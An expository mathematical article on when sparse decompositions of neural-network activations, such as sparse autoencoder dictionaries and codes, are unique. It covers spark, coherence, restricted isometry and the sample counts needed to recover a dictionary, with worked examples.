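# When decompositions of neural activations are unique, and which identifiability conditions can be checked

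## What it means for a decomposition of activations to be unique

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network. Much of the field relies on recording an activation, the vector of numbers that a network computes at some layer for one token of text or one patch of an image, and writing it as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Researchers then look at which inputs give a direction a large weight, name the direction, and treat it as one of the network's concepts. Whether this last step is justified depends partly on whether a different collection of directions could have fitted the same activations equally well. Statisticians call this the question of uniqueness, or identifiability. Researchers in signal processing and remote sensing studied it long before anyone asked it about language models.

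### The model, and why researchers fit it

Reading an activation one coordinate, or neuron, at a time mostly fails. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, reports that single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection. Two hypotheses might explain this. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, which need not line up with any neuron. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network encodes more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other and each neuron contributes to many of them. Neither hypothesis is established. The survey lists concepts that networks represent nonlinearly and notes that neurons can respond to several concepts even without superposition.

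Together, the hypotheses suggest the model X ≈ DZ. The columns of X are N activations of dimension n. D is the dictionary, and its m columns, called atoms, are the candidate concepts. Each column of Z is a code, which contains the coefficients that express one activation in terms of the atoms. At most k coefficients in each code are nonzero, and the positions of the nonzero ones form the code's support. The running example has n = 768, m = 4096 and k = 40. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses these sizes for both Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and the vision model DINOv2. A dictionary of this size is overcomplete, meaning that it has more atoms than the activations have dimensions.

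The usual tool for fitting the model is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network whose encoder computes a code z = σ(W(x − b)) from an activation x and whose decoder computes the reconstruction Dz + b. Practitioners call the coefficients in z latents. In the older design, σ is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. In the TopK design, σ keeps the k largest coefficients and zeroes the rest. Training normally holds the atoms at unit length, because otherwise it could lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the atoms to compensate. Classical sparse coding solves a separate optimization problem for each activation, whereas an SAE computes the code in one encoder pass, which takes little enough compute to scale to billions of tokens.

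### Two dictionaries for the same points

Nothing in X ≈ DZ singles out D. Take any invertible m × m matrix B. Then

DZ = (DB)(B⁻¹Z),

so the dictionary DB with codes B⁻¹Z reconstructs every activation exactly as well. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, conclude that factorization is a useful problem only once someone adds structure, by constraining the factors or penalizing some of them. If m is at most n and the factors have full rank, there are no other alternatives: Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017), in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, use the fact that an invertible matrix links any two exact factorizations. Overcomplete dictionaries leave more room. A 768 × 4096 matrix sends at least 3,328 dimensions' worth of code vectors to zero, and adding any of those vectors to a code leaves the reconstruction untouched.

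For example, suppose we have three activations in two dimensions and two dictionaries, D and D′. D has atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and D′ has atoms (3, 1) and (1, 3).

| Activation | Code in D | Code in D′ |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (0, 1) |
| (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (½, ½) |

Here B is the matrix with columns (3, 1) and (1, 3), and both fits are exact. But the activation (3, 1) is a mixture of two concepts under D and a pure instance of one concept under D′. Deleting the first atom's contribution from (3, 1) therefore leaves (0, 1) under D and (0, 0) under D′. The same edit to a "concept" becomes a different edit to the network, which *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives as a reason to care about uniqueness.

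Every number in the table is nonnegative, so requiring nonnegativity does not single out one decomposition, but requiring sparsity can. If the data were only (3, 1) and (1, 3), and each code could use only one atom, the two atoms would have to lie along those two points, and D′ would be the only solution up to the order and scale of its atoms. When the data also include (2, 2), the same constraint requires a third atom along (1, 1), which makes the dictionary overcomplete.

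More data do not always help either. Suppose the coefficients are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance one, and let R be any rotation. The probability density of z depends only on the length of z, which R preserves, so Rz has the same distribution as z. Since Dz = (DRᵀ)(Rz), the dictionary DRᵀ generates activations with exactly the distribution that D generates, namely a Gaussian with covariance DDᵀ. With two sources and a turn of 45 degrees, the new sources are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Each has variance one, their covariance is zero, and for jointly Gaussian variables that makes them independent. An infinite sample could not tell the two dictionaries apart. (Other distributions do betray a rotation, and methods based on independence exploit that.)

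### Which differences count

Reordering the atoms of a decomposition is harmless, and so is doubling an atom's length while halving its coefficients. A factorization X = DZ is therefore essentially unique if every other factorization X = D′Z′ under the same constraints differs from it only by such reordering and scaling. In symbols, there are a permutation π and nonzero numbers αⱼ such that atom j of D′ is αⱼ times atom π(j) of D, and row j of Z′ is row π(j) of Z divided by αⱼ. *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software* (Gillis and Luce, 2024) uses this definition. For an SAE, requiring unit-length atoms fixes the scale up to sign, and requiring nonnegative coefficients fixes the sign.

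The phrase "under the same constraints" matters because, as Fu and colleagues point out, the same nonnegative factorization can be identifiable under one fitting criterion and not under another. The three points above are an example. Nonnegativity alone allows both D and D′. Suppose we also scale each atom so that its coefficients sum to one over the three points, and minimize the area of the parallelogram that the atoms span. The area is 36 for D and 18 for D′, and by Fu and colleagues' theorem D′ is the only minimizer. Whether a decomposition is unique therefore depends on the class of models and on which differences we ignore. Squires and Ravikumar include both in their definition.

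### Four questions that are easy to run together

Even when the dictionary is known, the codes may be ambiguous, so a researcher may not be able to tell which concepts are active. With atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and k = 2, the activation (3, 1) is three of the first atom plus one of the second, two of the first plus one of the third, or three of the third minus two of the second. Nelson and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. For certain unit-length dictionaries, if every atom is sometimes used, any continuous k-sparse encoder has an alternative with the same reconstruction accuracy that activates different atoms on a non-negligible share of inputs.

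Usually the dictionary D is unknown, so we must also ask whether the data determine it. Uniqueness can fail in more ways because D and Z are both free. A theorem that guarantees unique codes for a known D does not guarantee that the data determine D.

A third question is whether independent fits to the same data distribution give nearly the same result. If they do, the model is statistically identifiable. For SAEs, Nelson and colleagues require that, in the limit of infinite data, a single matching of atoms, allowing sign flips, brings the dictionaries and codes from two fits within fixed error bounds of each other. Researchers can measure this by training twice and comparing the results.

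Finally, structural identifiability holds when the fit recovers the factors that generated the data. This is stronger than agreement between fits. If every fit lies within ε of the true factors, up to order and sign, then any two fits lie within 2ε of each other. The converse fails, as the three points show. The singular value decomposition of the matrix X with these points as columns always returns the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), up to scale, because these are the eigenvectors of XXᵀ, with eigenvalues 24 and 4. Every run therefore returns the same directions, but they are wrong whether the generating dictionary was D or D′.

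This gap matters for interpretability because researchers would like to say that they have found the network's own concepts. Nelson and colleagues observe that nobody can evaluate structural identifiability without access to the true concepts. No list of these exists for a trained language model, and its activations may not have a single set of true factors at all. Agreement between runs therefore doesn't establish that researchers have found the true factors, although disagreement is evidence that they haven't.

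### Tied optima and runs that stop short

Two training runs can return different dictionaries for two reasons. The fitting problem may have several best solutions, in which case a perfect optimizer would still return different answers, or it may have one best solution that the optimizer failed to reach. Identifiability theorems address only the first case. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) states both of its definitions over the set of minimizers of the expected loss, so they don't apply to a run that stops at a poor local optimum.

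When two runs give different decompositions, it is often hard to tell whether the optimum isn't unique or the optimization failed. If the runs end with clearly different losses, at least one of them missed the optimum. If the losses match, both runs may have found tied optima, or both may be stuck at suboptimal solutions with the same loss. A few problems can be rewritten so that no suboptimal local optima remain. Dorrell and colleagues rewrite a family of factorization problems in terms of ZᵀZ, the matrix of dot products between codes, and show that the rewritten problems are convex when there are enough latents, so every local optimum in ZᵀZ is a global one. This helps them prove theorems but doesn't give a practical algorithm, because optimizing over the relevant set of matrices is intractable.

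For SAEs, the evidence is less clear. When Nelson and colleagues gave one of their models a more expressive encoder, different runs agreed almost perfectly on synthetic data. On Pythia-160M, the same change reduced the mean squared error from 0.179 to 0.148, but the overlap between the supports from different runs (the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either) also fell, from 0.526 to 0.375. They conclude that optimization is the main remaining obstacle. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if there were many nearly equally good solutions.

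### What "checkable" can mean

A uniqueness theorem is only as useful as its conditions, and people call a condition checkable in at least three senses.

A condition is checkable in the strongest sense if an algorithm can prove it in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms, can be checked this way. With 4,096 atoms, a laptop can compare all 8,386,560 pairs in about a second. If the coherence is below a theorem's threshold, the computation is a certificate, or proof, that the condition holds.

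Other conditions either hold or fail for any given matrix, but checking them is NP-hard in general, so no polynomial-time algorithm works for every matrix unless P = NP. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, proved that it is NP-hard to compute the spark of a matrix (the smallest number of linearly dependent columns) or its restricted isometry constant, which measures how far small sets of columns are from being orthogonal. Brute force is infeasible at the sizes in use because a matrix with 4,096 columns has about 3 × 10⁹⁶ sets of 40 columns.

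NP-hardness describes the worst case, so particular instances can still be manageable. The sufficiently scattered condition, which requires nonnegative codes to spread widely enough, is NP-hard to check in general. Gillis and Luce first run a polynomial-time test that every qualifying matrix must pass, so failing it proves that the condition doesn't hold. They then run a global optimization solver, which proves that the condition holds if it completes its search without finding a violation. This method gives exact answers for up to a few dozen atoms. If the solver runs out of time, the result is inconclusive, although Gillis and Luce consider the condition likely to hold.

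The weakest sense covers conditions on the data distribution, which a researcher can only estimate from samples. Nelson and colleagues replace the restricted isometry property, which applies to every small set of atoms, with a version that applies only to the atoms active in pairs of inputs that actually occur. This version is far easier to measure, but measuring it on samples can't prove that it holds. A condition that fails for one pair in ten million will nearly always pass a test on a hundred thousand pairs.

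### Testing the fitted factors in place of the true ones

Many theorems have the form "if the true factors satisfy condition C, the fit recovers them". The true factors are unknown, so researchers cannot check C directly, however much computing power they have. In practice, they test C on the fitted factors and hope that the result carries over to the true ones.

Squires and Ravikumar work out what such a test establishes for an SAE. Consider the class of sparse linear models whose dictionaries have spark greater than 2k and whose codes can take every sparse form. If the trained decoder D satisfies the spark bound, any other model in the class that generates the same distribution has the same dictionary up to order and scale. This does not show that the network's activations came from a model in the class, and a dictionary that violates the bound might fit them equally well. The guarantee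 also concerns the distribution that the fitted model generates, and real SAEs do not reproduce their data exactly. The standard TopK model in Nelson and colleagues' Pythia experiment left a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations of unit length. Squires and Ravikumar leave open what identifiability means when no model in the class matches the data.

The three points illustrate how a fit can pass a separability test without recovering the dictionary that generated the data. Suppose that D generated them, with codes (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). Neither atom ever appears alone in these codes, so the data violate separability, the condition that every component appears alone in at least one data point. Fitting the points by the minimum-area rule gives D′, and in the codes of D′ each atom does appear alone, one at (3, 1) and the other at (1, 3). The fitted factors therefore pass the separability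 test. Passing correctly establishes that D′ is the only minimum-area fit, but the data came from D.

A fitted dictionary that misses a theorem's threshold may still be unique, because most of the theorems give only sufficient conditions.

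## When sparse codes are unique for a known dictionary

Suppose we know the right dictionary D, so the only unknown is the code z of an activation x = Dz. If D is overcomplete, every x still has infinitely many codes, but a code may be unique among sparse codes, depending on how sparse they are.

### The spark theorem

The spark of a dictionary D is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. It is one more than the Kruskal rank, which appears in Kruskal's uniqueness theorem for tensors. Every k-sparse code is unique, meaning that no two different codes with at most k nonzero coefficients produce the same activation, exactly when 2k < spark(D).

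If Dz = Dz′ for two different k-sparse codes, then D(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, some set of at most 2k atoms is linearly dependent, so spark(D) ≤ 2k. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals and Images* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) gives this argument, and *Full Spark Frames* (Alexeev, Cahill and Mixon, 2011) also states the converse. If spark(D) ≤ 2k, some nonzero vector v with at most 2k nonzero entries satisfies Dv = 0. These entries can be split into two groups of at most k. If z contains one group and z′ contains the negatives of the other, then z − z′ = v, so z and z′ are different k-sparse codes with Dz = Dz′.

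Four atoms in three dimensions show how the condition fails:

d₁ = (1, 0, 1), d₂ = (−1, 0, 1), d₃ = (0, 1, 1), d₄ = (0, −1, 1).

Any three of them are linearly independent, so the spark is 4, the largest value possible in three dimensions. Codes with one atom are therefore unique, but codes with two atoms are not always, since d₁ + d₂ = d₃ + d₄ = (0, 0, 2). This activation has two exact codes that are 2-sparse and nonnegative, and they share no atoms. One researcher could report that concepts 1 and 2 are active and another that concepts 3 and 4 are, and no one could tell from the activation which report is correct.

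For SAEs with nonnegative latents, the spark condition is sufficient for unique codes but not necessary. If two nonnegative codes a and b give the same activation, then v = a − b satisfies Dv = 0, and v can be positive only where a is nonzero and negative only where b is nonzero. Nonnegative k-sparse codes are therefore unique exactly when no nonzero v with Dv = 0 has at most k positive and at most k negative entries. The four atoms above fail this condition at k = 2 because v = (1, 1, −1, −1), so nonnegativity doesn't make their codes unique. If we replace d₄ with d₁ + d₂ + d₃, the spark is still 4, and signed 2-sparse codes are still ambiguous because d₁ + d₂ = d₄ − d₃. But v is now (1, 1, 1, −1), which has three entries of one sign, so every nonnegative 2-sparse code is unique.

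### The most that coherence can certify

Finding the spark takes a search over sets of atoms, so researchers often bound it using the coherence μ, which involves only pairs. Let the atoms have unit length and suppose that p of them are dependent, with c₁d₁ + … + c_p d_p = 0. Let cⱼ be the largest coefficient in absolute value, and take the dot product of the equation with dⱼ. The other p − 1 terms have to cancel cⱼ, and each is at most μ|cⱼ| in size, so (p − 1)μ ≥ 1. Hence spark(D) ≥ 1 + 1/μ, and every k-sparse code is unique if

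k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

Bruckstein and colleagues derive the same bound from a theorem about eigenvalues. They also show that two practical algorithms find the code under this condition. Orthogonal matching pursuit adds one atom at a time, and basis pursuit minimizes the sum of the absolute coefficients by linear programming. The spark theorem does not provide such an algorithm. In the four-atom example, μ = ½, so the bound guarantees uniqueness for k = 1, and uniqueness fails for k = 2.

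Coherence can't be arbitrarily small when m > n. The matrix DᵀD has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to m, and at most n of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is therefore at least m²/n. That sum also equals the sum of the squared entries of DᵀD, which is at most m + m(m − 1)μ². Rearranging gives the Welch bound,

μ ≥ √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))).

For n = 768 and m = 4096, this means μ ≥ 0.0325. The uniqueness condition becomes k < 15.9, so coherence can certify at most k = 15. Certifying k = 40 requires a coherence below 1/79, or about 0.0127. By the Welch bound, no dictionary with more than 875 atoms in 768 dimensions has coherence that low, so the test fails at k = 40 for every dictionary of the running example's size. Most dictionaries have coherence well above the Welch bound. If the 4,096 atoms point in random directions, the largest of the 8.4 million pairwise cosines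 is typically about 0.19, which certifies only k = 3.

### Why the spark gives 384

Alexeev and colleagues report that a matrix whose entries are independent continuous random variables has spark n + 1 with probability one. For the running example, this spark is 769, so every code with up to 384 atoms is unique. The figure of 15 from coherence is also correct, and the two differ partly because they apply to different dictionaries.

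The coherence bound has to hold for every dictionary with a given μ. When n is a perfect square, a signal made of √n evenly spaced spikes is also a sum of √n sinusoids. Tropp (2010) uses this example in *The Sparsity Gap* to show that the coherence condition can't improve in general. A real-valued example in 1,024 dimensions joins the identity matrix to a Hadamard matrix (an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign). The coherence is 1/32, slightly below the minimum for the running example, yet some vectors are both a sum of 32 spikes and a sum of 32 Hadamard columns. So no theorem that uses only the coherence can guarantee uniqueness for k = 32 at μ = 0.0325, let alone for k = 40.

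The figure of 384, by contrast, holds for almost all dictionaries but has exceptions. Training doesn't draw atoms at random, so the figure may not hold for a particular trained dictionary. Low coherence doesn't guarantee a large spark either. Bruckstein and colleagues write that dictionaries meeting the Welch bound have spark n + 1, but Alexeev and colleagues point out that Steiner equiangular tight frames meet the bound and have particularly small spark.

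Bruckstein and colleagues tested typical behavior on a 100 × 200 Gaussian dictionary. Its spark of 101 guarantees uniqueness up to k = 50, while its coherence of 0.424 guarantees it only for k = 1. They generated 100 random sparse codes for each value of k, and both matching pursuit and basis pursuit recovered the true code for every k up to 26.

### Noise and the restricted isometry property

The rest of the gap comes from noise. Spark depends only on which sets of atoms are exactly linearly dependent. If an SAE learns the same atom twice, the spark is 2 and no code that uses the atom is unique. Tilting one copy by a billionth of a radian can raise the spark to 769, but the two copies remain interchangeable in practice. More generally, Alexeev and colleagues point out that a full-spark matrix can have badly conditioned submatrices, meaning that some combinations of a few atoms nearly cancel.

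The restricted isometry property (RIP) measures how close to cancelling they come. D has the RIP of order 2k with constant δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most 2k nonzero entries. If δ < 1, no such z except zero satisfies Dz = 0, so spark(D) > 2k and k-sparse codes are unique. Tillmann and Pfetsch note that uniqueness needs only the left-hand inequality.

What the RIP adds is an error bound. Suppose two k-sparse codes z and z′ each reconstruct x to within a distance ε. Their reconstructions are then at most 2ε apart, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, so the left-hand inequality gives

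‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ).

*Can We Allow Linear Dependencies in the Dictionary in the Sparse Synthesis Framework?* (Giryes and Elad, 2013) states the bound in this form and describes the RIP as an extension of the spark to noisy data. For the twin atoms, δ is so close to 1 that the bound is almost three billion times the reconstruction error.

Coherence gives a similar bound, because δ is never more than (2k − 1)μ. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) proved this version in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*. At the smallest possible coherence for the running example, the error multiplier is 2.8 for k = 8 and 8.4 for k = 15. These multipliers are modest, but real reconstruction errors are large. For Nelson and colleagues' TopK model on Pythia-160M, ε is about 0.41 (the square root of the mean squared error) on activations of unit length. Even with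 δ = 0, two codes that fit this well could be 0.81 apart, which is most of the activation's length.

Two codes can be close but have different supports, since a small coefficient may vanish from one of them or move to another atom. Donoho and colleagues therefore treat the support as a separate question. Bruckstein and colleagues show that matching pursuit recovers the correct support if k < (1 + 1/μ)/2 − ε/(μ·z_min), where ε is the reconstruction error and z_min is the smallest absolute value of any nonzero coefficient. With μ = 0.0325 and k = 10, every active coefficient has to be more than 5.2 times the reconstruction error, so weakly active concepts are the first to lose the guarantee.

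Random dictionaries have good RIP constants when k is small. This may well hold at k = 40, but the usual proof doesn't establish it. That proof bounds the probability that a given set of 2k Gaussian atoms is nearly dependent, then multiplies the bound by the number of such sets. At n = 768 and m = 4096, it works only up to about k = 20.

### The cost of checking

Coherence is easy to compute, but computing the spark or the RIP constant is NP-hard. At k = 40, a brute-force search would have to examine all of the roughly 6 × 10¹⁶⁹ sets of 80 atoms.

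Tillmann and Pfetsch prove that the spark is hard to compute by turning a graph into a matrix with one column for each edge. They choose the entries so that the matrix has a dependent set of q(q − 1)/2 columns exactly when the graph contains q vertices that are all joined to one another. Finding such a group of vertices is a standard NP-complete problem. Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012), in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard*, reduce the spark problem to the RIP. If a matrix has integer entries and every set of k columns is independent, the Gram matrix of each set has a positive integer determinant. The determinant is therefore at least 1, which keeps the smallest eigenvalue a known distance above zero. A fast test for the RIP with δ just below 1 would therefore give a fast test for the spark.

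Listing one dependent set of atoms proves that a spark condition fails, and anyone can verify the dependence by elimination. No comparably short proof that the condition holds is known in general. Tillmann and Pfetsch show that deciding whether a matrix has the maximum spark is coNP-complete, so short proofs for every such matrix would imply NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Bandeira and colleagues point out, however, that coherence easily certifies the RIP when k is small.

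### Almost every code, and random supports

The theorems so far give conditions under which every k-sparse code is unique, which may be more than a researcher needs. In the four-atom example, d₁ and d₂ span one plane, d₃ and d₄ span another, and the planes meet in a line. Only activations on that line can be written both as a combination of d₁ and d₂ and as a combination of d₃ and d₄. The activation 2d₁ + d₂ is not on that line and has no other 2-sparse code.

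Tropp turns this observation into a theorem about generic coefficients, which are drawn from a continuous distribution, so exact coincidences such as z₁ = z₂ have probability zero. Let S be an independent set of atoms and T any other set. If the atoms in S and T together span more than |T| dimensions, then with probability one an activation built from S has no code on T. For a dictionary with spark 769, this makes almost every code unique up to k = 767, about twice the limit for every code to be unique.

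The theorem also lets us check uniqueness for some individual supports. For example, a support might consist of 40 independent atoms from a dictionary with coherence μ = 0.0325. By Tropp's bounds, for almost every activation built from these atoms, any code that avoids all 40 needs at least 155 atoms. Any alternative code with 40 atoms or fewer must keep 39 of the original atoms. Replacing the remaining atom can work only if the new one lies in the span of the original 40, which a computer can quickly test for each of the other 4,056 atoms. If none does, codes on that support are unique at k = 40, except for a set of coefficients with probability zero. At a coherence of 0.19, which is typical for random directions, these bounds give no guarantee at k = 40.

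Even with generic coefficients, noise can make a code ambiguous, because the spans of two supports can nearly coincide. To handle noise, researchers ask whether most supports are well conditioned. *Random Subdictionaries and Coherence Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery* (2013) defines a statistical RIP: for a uniformly random set S of k atoms, all eigenvalues of D_SᵀD_S lie within δ of 1 with probability at least 1 − η. According to *Restricted isometry property of random subdictionaries* (2015), Tropp proved that this holds if μ is at most a constant over log m and ‖D‖², the squared largest singular value, is at most a constant times m/(k log m). Both μ and ‖D‖² are easy to compute. For the best-balanced dictionaries, k can then grow like n/log m, which is 92 in the running example, while worst-case coherence arguments only cover k up to about √n, or 28. But the theorem doesn't specify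 its constants, so we can't use it to check whether k = 40 qualifies.

Coherent pairs remain a problem even for random supports. A random set of 40 atoms contains 780 pairs, so if about 10,750 of the dictionary's 8.4 million pairs are nearly parallel, the average support contains one of them. Schnass (2026), in *Conditioning of incoherent sub-dictionaries sampled from a coherent dictionary*, therefore studies random supports after discarding any that contain a pair with cosine above a cutoff μ₀. The remaining supports are well conditioned with high probability for k up to the order of n/log m. Schnass gives explicit constants: the probability that an eigenvalue is more than r away from 1 is at most

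54m · exp(−min{r/(6μ₀), mr²/(36k‖D‖²)}).

With n = 768, m = 4096, k = 40 and r = 1, this upper bound on a probability is above 100,000 even for the smallest possible ‖D‖, and it drops below 1 only at k = 1. The theorem describes how the limit scales with dimension, but its bound is uninformative at this size.

Sampling is more informative: if a researcher draws 10,000 random supports, computes the singular values for each and finds no bad support, then the share of bad supports is below 0.03 percent with 95 percent confidence. To compare two codes, each draw should include the atoms of both, up to 80 in total. The estimate holds only for the distribution sampled, and a network's concepts don't occur uniformly. *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation* (2020) extends the theory to atoms that appear with unequal frequency, but these frequencies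 alone don't capture which concepts tend to appear together. Nelson and colleagues' test doesn't require a model of these co-occurrences because it uses observed pairs of supports.

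## When the dictionary itself can be recovered from sparse data

An SAE learns D and the codes together, so another decomposition of the same activations can differ in both. Sparsity may still determine the dictionary. Activations that use the same k atoms all lie in one k-dimensional subspace, and any other dictionary with k-sparse codes must also fit the activations in each of these subspaces.

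### From samples to subspaces to atoms

The argument is simplest for k = 1. Suppose that no two of the m atoms of D are parallel and that each appears alone in some activation. If another dictionary D′ with m atoms also represents every activation using one atom, it must have an atom along each of these m directions. One atom can't lie along two of them, so D′ has the same atoms as D, up to order and scale.

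For larger k, each activation is a sum of several atoms, and *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2015) separates the atoms in two stages. Suppose that many activations have the same support S, which contains k atoms, and that any k of these activations are linearly independent. The rival dictionary gives each one a support from C(m, k) possibilities, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms from m. If there are more than (k − 1)·C(m, k) of these activations, at least k of them also share a rival support S′. Those k activations span the same space as the atoms in S. They also lie in the span of the rival atoms in S′, which has at most k dimensions, so the two spans are equal.

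The second stage intersects the spans. If D satisfies the spark condition, the spans of two supports meet only in the span of the atoms they share, because any other common point would have two different k-sparse codes. For example, if D has three linearly independent atoms and k = 2, the plane spanned by atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane spanned by atoms 1 and 3 in the line through atom 1. If the rival dictionary's atoms 2 and 3 span the first plane and its atoms 1 and 2 span the second, then its atom 2 lies in both planes and must be parallel to atom 1 of D.

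This step can fail without the spark condition. In the four-atom example from the previous section, two disjoint pairs of atoms span planes that intersect along (0, 0, 1), a direction that isn't in the dictionary.

### The number of samples

Hillar and Sommer construct a single list of codes that works for every dictionary satisfying the spark condition. The construction uses k·C(m, k) activations for each support, or k·C(m, k)² in total.

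If D is fixed and the coefficients are random, k + 1 activations per support are enough, with probability one. The probability is zero that k + 1 activations lie in the same k-dimensional subspace unless they all have the same support. Each of a rival dictionary's C(m, k) subspaces can therefore contain at most k + 1 activations. Since there are (k + 1)·C(m, k) activations, each of these subspaces must contain exactly k + 1, all with the same true support. If the supports are random too, Hillar and Sommer estimate that (k + 1)·C(m, k)/β activations are enough with probability at least 1 − β.

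Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved uniqueness from (k + 1)·C(m, k) activations in 2006, but they imposed conditions on the atoms and codes of any alternative decomposition. Hillar and Sommer require only that the alternative have m atoms and k-sparse codes. This matters for SAEs because training does not guarantee that a decoder satisfies the spark condition.

### Fewer supports, noise and surplus atoms

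Real activations are unlikely to contain every combination of k concepts. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that a small collection of supports can be enough to recover the dictionary, provided that each atom appears in the same number r of supports and the supports containing a given atom have no other atom in common. For example, we could arrange the m atoms in a circle and use every run of k neighbors, which gives m supports and r = k. If m = k², we could instead arrange the atoms in a square and use its rows and columns, which takes only 128 supports for 4,096 atoms and k = 64.

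The spark condition also becomes weaker, because only the atoms in the union of any two supports have to be linearly independent. In Garfinkle and Hillar's example, D consists of the five coordinate vectors e₁, …, e₅ and a sixth atom e₁ + e₃ + e₅. With k = 2, the dictionary fails the spark condition because atoms 1, 3, 5 and 6 are linearly dependent. But if the six atoms are arranged in order around a circle and the supports are the pairs of neighbors, no two supports together contain all four, so the data still determine the dictionary.

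The theorem also holds with noise. If the rival's reconstructions are all within ε of the original ones, and ε is small enough, then its atoms match the originals to within C₁ε, where the constant C₁ depends on D, the supports and the codes. Some upper limit on ε is necessary because a fit with too much error can merge two concepts into one. For example, if two unit-length atoms d₁ and d₂ are at right angles and each appears alone with coefficient one, the single atom ½(d₁ + d₂) reconstructs both activations to within 0.71.

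Researchers choose an SAE's width without knowing how many concepts there are. Garfinkle and Hillar therefore let the rival dictionary have m′ ≥ m atoms. If m′(r − 1) < mr, the rival must contain at least m − (r − 1)(m′ − m) of the original atoms. When r is large, this guarantee shrinks quickly as the rival gains atoms. For 4,096 atoms and circular supports with k = 40, a rival with 100 surplus atoms is guaranteed to contain at least 196 of the originals, and with more than 105 surplus atoms the theorem guarantees none. A second theorem covers fits that minimize the average number of active atoms instead of limiting each code to k, but it requires even more samples.

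### Confirming that a proposed solution is unique

These results give a procedure for testing a fitted dictionary D. The procedure takes as inputs D, the codes of N activations, a bound η on the reconstruction error of every activation, and the number of atoms m′ that a rival dictionary may have.

1. Choose a collection of k-atom supports that meets the two conditions above: each atom appears r times, and the supports containing it share nothing else.
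2. For each chosen support, check that more than (k − 1)·C(m′, k) activations use it and that any k of their codes are linearly independent.
3. For every pair of chosen supports, compute the smallest singular value of the atoms in their union. It must be positive.
4. Compute C₁ = (r + 1)a/((1 − ξ)ℓ). Here a is the length of the longest atom. The number ξ, between 0 and 1, comes from the angles between the spans of r + 1 supports, and takes its worst value over all such sets. To get ℓ, take the smallest singular value of any k reconstructions with the same support and divide it by √k.
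5. Set ε = 2η, and check that ε < L₂/C₁, where L₂ is the smallest singular value of any two atoms, divided by √2.

The last step uses 2η because D and the rival can each miss an activation by η. If every check succeeds and m′ = m, all rivals that fit within η have the atoms of D to within C₁ε, after reordering and rescaling. For the codes, let L₂ₖ be the smallest singular value of any 2k atoms, divided by √(2k). If L₂ₖ > C₁ε, the aligned codes z and z′ of an activation satisfy

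‖z − z′‖₁ ≤ ε(1 + C₁‖z‖₁)/(L₂ₖ − C₁ε),

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values.

This would be an unusually strong certificate because the procedure tests only the fitted factors, yet its conclusion covers every k-sparse dictionary of the stated size that fits the data. If the activations came from such a dictionary, with noise of at most η, that dictionary is among those covered and must match the fitted one. As with most of these theorems, a failed check is inconclusive.

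Garfinkle and Hillar describe the procedure as effective but not efficient in general. Step 3 is manageable in the running example because the 4,096 circular supports make about 8.4 million pairs, each with at most 80 atoms. But step 4 covers every set of 41 supports, and there are about 3 × 10⁹⁸ such sets. Even deciding whether quantities like ℓ are positive is NP-hard.

The error tolerance is also very small. Suppose that the atoms have unit length and the reconstructions are no longer than one. With circular supports, C₁ is then at least 41√40, or about 259, and L₂ is at most 0.71. So η has to be below 0.0014 for every activation. The TopK model that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a typical error of 0.41, about 300 times too large. (Garfinkle and Hillar suggest that random noise may do much less damage than the worst-case noise in their proof.)

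### Forty atoms out of 4,096

If an SAE trains on 500 million tokens, the data would contain fewer than one in 10⁸⁷ of the roughly 3 × 10⁹⁶ possible supports, even if every token had a different support. The table gives the number of activations that each theorem requires for m = 4096.

| Guarantee | k = 2 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, one list of codes for every suitable D | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ |
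| Hillar and Sommer, fixed D, random coefficients on every support | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁹⁸ |
| Hillar and Sommer, fixed D, random supports, probability 0.95 | 5 × 10⁸ | 2.6 × 10⁹⁹ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, circular supports | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁰¹ |

At k = 40, all four results require too many samples to be practical. Hillar and Sommer's sample counts for random coefficients are feasible, or nearly so, at k = 2, but at k = 3 even the smaller count is 46 billion. Garfinkle and Hillar's result requires only 4,096 supports, but more than 10⁹⁸ activations on each, because a rival dictionary may still use any of the C(m, k) supports. The "polynomial number of distinct sparse supports" in their abstract therefore does not mean a polynomial number of samples.

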